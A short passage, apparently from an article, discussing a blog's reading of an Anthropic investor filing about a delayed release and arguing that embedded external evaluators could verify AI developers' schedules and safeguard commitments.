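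Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, listing it among the business risks in a filing on 26 October. The post argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But no outsider saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to begin. Embedded evaluators could check both the schedule and the safeguards, and Charnock and colleagues list compliance with pacing commitments among the things such evaluators might one day examine.
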